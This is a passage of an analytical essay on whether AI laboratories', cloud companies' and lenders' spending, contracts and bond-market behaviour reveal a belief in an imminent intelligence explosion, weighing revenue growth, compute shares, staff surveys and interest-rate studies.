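| Anthropic, $518 billion over ten years | $52 billion | $104 billion | 15% |
| Anthropic, $800 billion over ten years | $80 billion | $160 billion | 33% |
| Anthropic, actual schedule to 2030 | $117 billion | $234 billion | 51% |
| OpenAI, $1.4 trillion over eight years | $175 billion | $350 billion | 91% |

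Very few companies of this size have ever grown by 51% a year for three years, but Anthropic grew by nearly that much in a single disappointing quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 businesses were each bringing Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. This doesn't guarantee that Anthropic can pay its bills, but it could do so with much slower growth than it has just had.

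This is harder for OpenAI. Its annualised revenue more than doubled in 2026, to about $50 billion. That growth would be fast enough if it continued, but it had recently stalled. Most of OpenAI's payments are also still to come. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about as much as its annualised revenue. If that was the first of the eight years, the other seven would average $193 billion.

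If both companies hit these targets, their combined revenue would be about $584 billion a year. *The amount that's been bet on AI*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that all American software developers together cost their employers $420–450 billion a year, and that the American jobs AI could help with pay about $8.5 trillion. So the companies can't reach the targets by selling only to programmers. They would need to earn about 7% of that $8.5 trillion, which would take very widespread use of AI in office work. Models only somewhat better than today's might be enough, without AI improving itself, if businesses adopted them quickly and rivals didn't force prices down.

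Shareholders seem to be counting on more than the suppliers are. According to PitchBook (2026), Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion made sense only if its revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030. That requires growth of 50–60% a year. Investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, and if the revenue needed rises in proportion, revenue has to grow by roughly 74–86% a year. This is still an ordinary kind of growth, but a chance of something much more dramatic would help to explain the price.

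### Who uses the compute

At the end of 2025, the laboratories most likely to start an explosion weren't using most of the world's AI chips, which suggests that the construction boom is not entirely a bet on one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still gives less than half.

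Epoch AI didn't attempt a full breakdown of the rest, but much of it goes to familiar businesses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division. Meta uses large models to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and in mid-2025 outsiders estimated that this used about as many chips as its most advanced AI work. Companies would have these uses for compute even if nobody expected an intelligence explosion.

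The laboratories' share of AI compute is growing. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

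Epoch AI's calculation suggests that orders for the 2030s would be a better test of belief in an explosion than the size of today's contracts. Until about the end of the decade, a laboratory needs only customers and investors to grow very quickly, because it can take chips from everyone else. A binding order for fourfold growth in the 2030s would be much harder to explain without an economic transformation. Anthropic's known payments decline after 2030, but this is weak evidence against such a belief because companies rarely order chips so far ahead.

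#### Inside the laboratories

Most of the compute inside the laboratories goes to research, and at OpenAI in 2024 most of that went to experiments and unreleased models.

AI agents could do very little research in 2024, so people were running those experiments. They ran them for the same reason that a drug company runs trials on many compounds it never sells. A laboratory that expected steady progress and fierce competition could easily divide its compute in the same way, so this division need not be preparation for automated research.

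OpenAI reported that coding agents' share of its research compute had risen 100-fold in six months, doubling about every four weeks. This is the closest match so far to what the explosion explanation predicts. But OpenAI hasn't published the starting share, so we can't tell how much compute the agents were using by the end. A starting share of 0.01% would mean they reached only 1% of research compute, while 0.5% would mean they reached half.

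Even so, the increase can't explain the contracts, because Altman described the $1.4 trillion plan in October 2025, before the increase happened. OpenAI can also move compute back to other work in an afternoon, so the shift mainly shows that agents had become worth running in 2026 and is little evidence of what OpenAI expects in 2030.

Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold over the previous year, much faster than its compute spending. That fits customer demand as the explanation for the spending better than it fits a company ignoring its customers to prepare for an explosion.

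### What people at the laboratories expect

People at the laboratories have published forecasts, which are more direct evidence of belief than spending is. Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, but such AI might not cause an explosion. Someone who agreed with Clark and thought such AI had an even chance of causing one would put the chance of an explosion at 30%.

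In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compared its staff with the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve.

The survey is good evidence that people at Anthropic expect rapid progress. It is weaker evidence that they expect an explosion, since AI could make a Nobel-level discovery after several more years of progress at today's pace. People who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and perhaps to answer the survey.

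Some laboratory leaders have described futures far beyond what their suppliers are building for. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimated the output of Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by treating it as 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year. These workers would add about $52 trillion to annual output, 22 times what Wachter and Wachter expect the whole AI sector to produce at the end of 2027.

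Amodei also says that Anthropic plans its purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts. A chief executive can expect something enormous and still sign only the contracts that the company could afford if it didn't happen. Contracts may therefore understate what laboratory leaders believe, and can overstate it when the leaders are simply short of chips.

### What the cloud companies' spending implies

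Cloud companies have less reason than the laboratories to believe in an explosion, and they are spending more. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $381 billion on capital investment in 2025 and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. Wachter and Wachter used these figures to work out how productive the companies must expect AI to be.

1. In 2022, before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion. If their equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, that was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion.
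2. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend about $2.45 trillion, although the 2027 part of this is an estimate.
3. A sensible company keeps building until one more data centre would only just pay for itself. In the model, this makes the amount of equipment worth owning rise in proportion to productivity.
4. The spending therefore makes sense if the AI sector has become about 2.7 times as productive.

A jump of that size would raise American output in 2030 by about 5%. That is many times what cautious economists such as Daron Acemoglu expect from AI, but it would be a one-time increase rather than an explosion.

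Wachter and Wachter also describe a "singularity" scenario, in which two more jumps of the same size follow and output in 2030 is 58% higher. They give it a 25% chance by assuming a 50% chance of a jump in each of two years, which they chose because 50% represents the greatest uncertainty. They didn't derive the 25% from the companies' spending, so it is not an estimate of how likely cloud companies think a singularity is.

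The 2.7 figure depends on several assumptions, as Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* points out. One is that the companies aren't overbuilding in a race for customers that only one of them can win. Wachter and Wachter checked this by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and still got a jump of 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta and 6.1 for Oracle. But the check doesn't cover defensive spending. If Google's leaders think AI could destroy the search business, they might spend $100 billion to protect profits they already have. In the model, this would look the same as expecting new profits.

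#### Does the spending need AGI?

The LessWrong essay draws a much bolder conclusion from the same data: that the cloud companies "really believe in AGI soon". Its author calculates that the companies will own equipment worth about $1.7 trillion by the end of 2027. To cover a 25% annual loss of value and a 15% return for shareholders, the equipment has to earn about $670 billion a year, which is 8% of the pay in American jobs that AI could help with. If the cloud companies keep a third of what AI saves their customers, the savings have to reach 24% of that pay.

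The calculation is helpful, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A program that saved an office worker two hours in an eight-hour day would provide a 25% saving without being anything like AGI. The essay also leaves out customers in other countries, who would make the target easier to reach. But its assumption that the cloud companies would keep a third of the value is generous. The essay cites an estimate that innovators have historically captured about 2% of the value they create, and cheap open-weight models could push the share down.

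In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the investor David Cahn argued that only AGI would justify the investments then being proposed for the next decade. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were mostly trying to sell the AI that already existed, while Oracle, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave were betting on AGI. He was puzzled that researchers were becoming less confident about AGI just as spending rose sharply.

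Cahn's argument is strongest for the largest proposals. Some people were discussing 250 gigawatts of data centres, which would cost nearly $12 trillion at the price per gigawatt that OpenAI gave that autumn. The argument is weaker for the contracts that companies have signed. Anthropic's annualised revenue was a little over $5 billion when he wrote, and a year later it was more than ten times that, so customers filled part of the gap he worried about. His division between cautious and reckless companies hasn't lasted. Analysts expect Microsoft's capital expenditure to rise 2.7-fold in 2026, compared with less than twofold at Meta. Either Microsoft has started betting on AGI too, or heavy spending isn't a reliable sign of that bet.

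Betting on AGI is also different from betting on an explosion. A company would earn a fortune from AI that could do most office jobs, even if that AI never improved.

Suppliers also have some protection. Sean calculates that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. A cloud company with such a contract mainly needs to believe that Anthropic will survive, or that somebody else will rent the chips if it doesn't. All three also own shares in Anthropic, so they would benefit from an explosion even if they don't expect one.

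The economist Servaas Storm argues in *Russell's Teapot* (2026) that AI is a bubble near its peak, citing cash shortages at important AI companies, a developing price war and disappointing productivity gains. If that's correct, many investors will lose money. But it wouldn't settle which belief is driving the boom, because people in a bubble can sincerely expect an explosion, ordinary demand for AI or just a higher share price next month.

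### Lenders and interest rates

Of all those funding AI, lenders have the least need to believe in an explosion. Someone who lends $100 for a year at 9%, the rate on Anthropic's deferred chip rent, gets back $109 whether the borrower ends up worth $1 trillion or $100 trillion. If a default would wipe out the whole loan, a lender who wants to earn 5% on average has to think the chance of default is below about 4%. Rising debt therefore shows that lenders expect AI companies to stay in business, but it is hardly any evidence that they expect an explosion.

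Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at interest rates across the whole economy instead. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) summarises the reasoning. People save because they expect the money to be useful later. If they expect to be very rich or dead in a few years, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise in both cases. This test is attractive because it works even if investors disagree about whether an explosion would be wonderful or fatal.

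In a simple textbook model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth rate of their spending. With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 20% growth, it would be 21%. In May 2026 the 30-year inflation-protected US government bond yielded 2.7%, according to Wachter and Wachter. Bond investors as a whole clearly didn't think an explosion was both near and nearly certain.

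A belief that an explosion is merely possible is much harder to rule out. Suppose an explosion would make the bond's repayment worthless to its owner, who would be either dead or too rich to need it. A 10% chance of this takes 10% off the value of a repayment due in 30 years, which raises the yearly yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance raises it by 2.3 points. Government borrowing or a change in inflation policy could easily hide the first effect, though probably not the second.

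People who expect very fast growth may also want safe bonds in case it doesn't happen. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-term growth rises to about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence against an explosion than the textbook model suggests.

#### What happens when a new model comes out

Another approach is to watch how bond yields move when investors get news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (*Pricing Transformative AI*, 2025) found that yields fell around the releases of major models, though exciting news should raise them if the interest-rate argument is right. They concluded that, under a simple model, investors must have come to expect less growth, worry less about extinction, or both.

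*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) extended the study to 30 releases by four laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell again and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. The pessimistic interpretation is therefore rather strange, because it requires investors to have expected less growth when AI was improving faster than people had thought. The new version concludes more cautiously that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

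*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions the idea that falling yields mean lower growth expectations. The bond investor PIMCO suggests two other causes. People worried about how AI will affect them may save more as a precaution, and faster growth could improve the government's finances and make its bonds more attractive. Either could push yields down even as investors became more optimistic about AI.

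The precautionary explanation is also a problem for the original argument. In Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's extreme cases, savings stop mattering. But an explosion might make the owners of AI companies rich and leave many other people without work, and those people would need their savings. If enough investors fear that outcome, a growing belief in an explosion could lower interest rates.

So the bond studies show that investors respond to AI news, but not how likely they think an explosion is. The level of interest rates is better evidence of what they believe, though it mainly shows that investors aren't nearly certain of an explosion.

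### Whether explosion talk sells shares

Sceptics often suspect that companies talk about self-improving AI because investors like to hear about it. Two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Salvaggio (2026) called the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom" in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He attributes much of AI's recent improvement to training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. He compares AI that improves itself without outside correction to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which produces a howl instead of a better sound.

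These arguments that the explosion won't happen don't settle the charge of promotion, because a company can sincerely believe something false or use a true claim to sell shares. If the spending itself were promotion, we would expect companies to announce far more than they are obliged to pay. OpenAI partly fits this pattern. Its partners in Stargate said that they "intended" to invest $500 billion, and OpenAI has so far paid a small fraction of the $1.4 trillion. Anthropic fits it badly, because it signed expensive contracts that it can't cancel, when an announcement would have cost nothing.

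Anthropic published its June report on self-improvement just after it filed to sell shares, which gives the charge more support. But the most frightening version of the story would be an odd sales pitch, and Anthropic mostly didn't use it as one in the prospectus. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. That is roughly what a company would do if it wanted investors to picture faster research without thinking much about losing control of it.

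Belief in an intelligence explosion is much older than AI companies' shares, so promotion can't explain the belief itself. I. J. Good had nothing to sell investors when he described the idea in 1965, and Yudkowsky, who has argued for an explosion since the 1990s, wants people to stop building advanced AI. But the money invested in AI does give companies a reason to repeat the claim more often and to sound more certain of it.

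These explanations should become easier to test now that Anthropic is a public company and has to publish its results every quarter. If its sales growth keeps slowing while its orders for research compute keep rising, customer demand will explain less of the spending. If it cuts those orders instead, an explosion was a smaller part of its plans than its executives' forecasts suggest.
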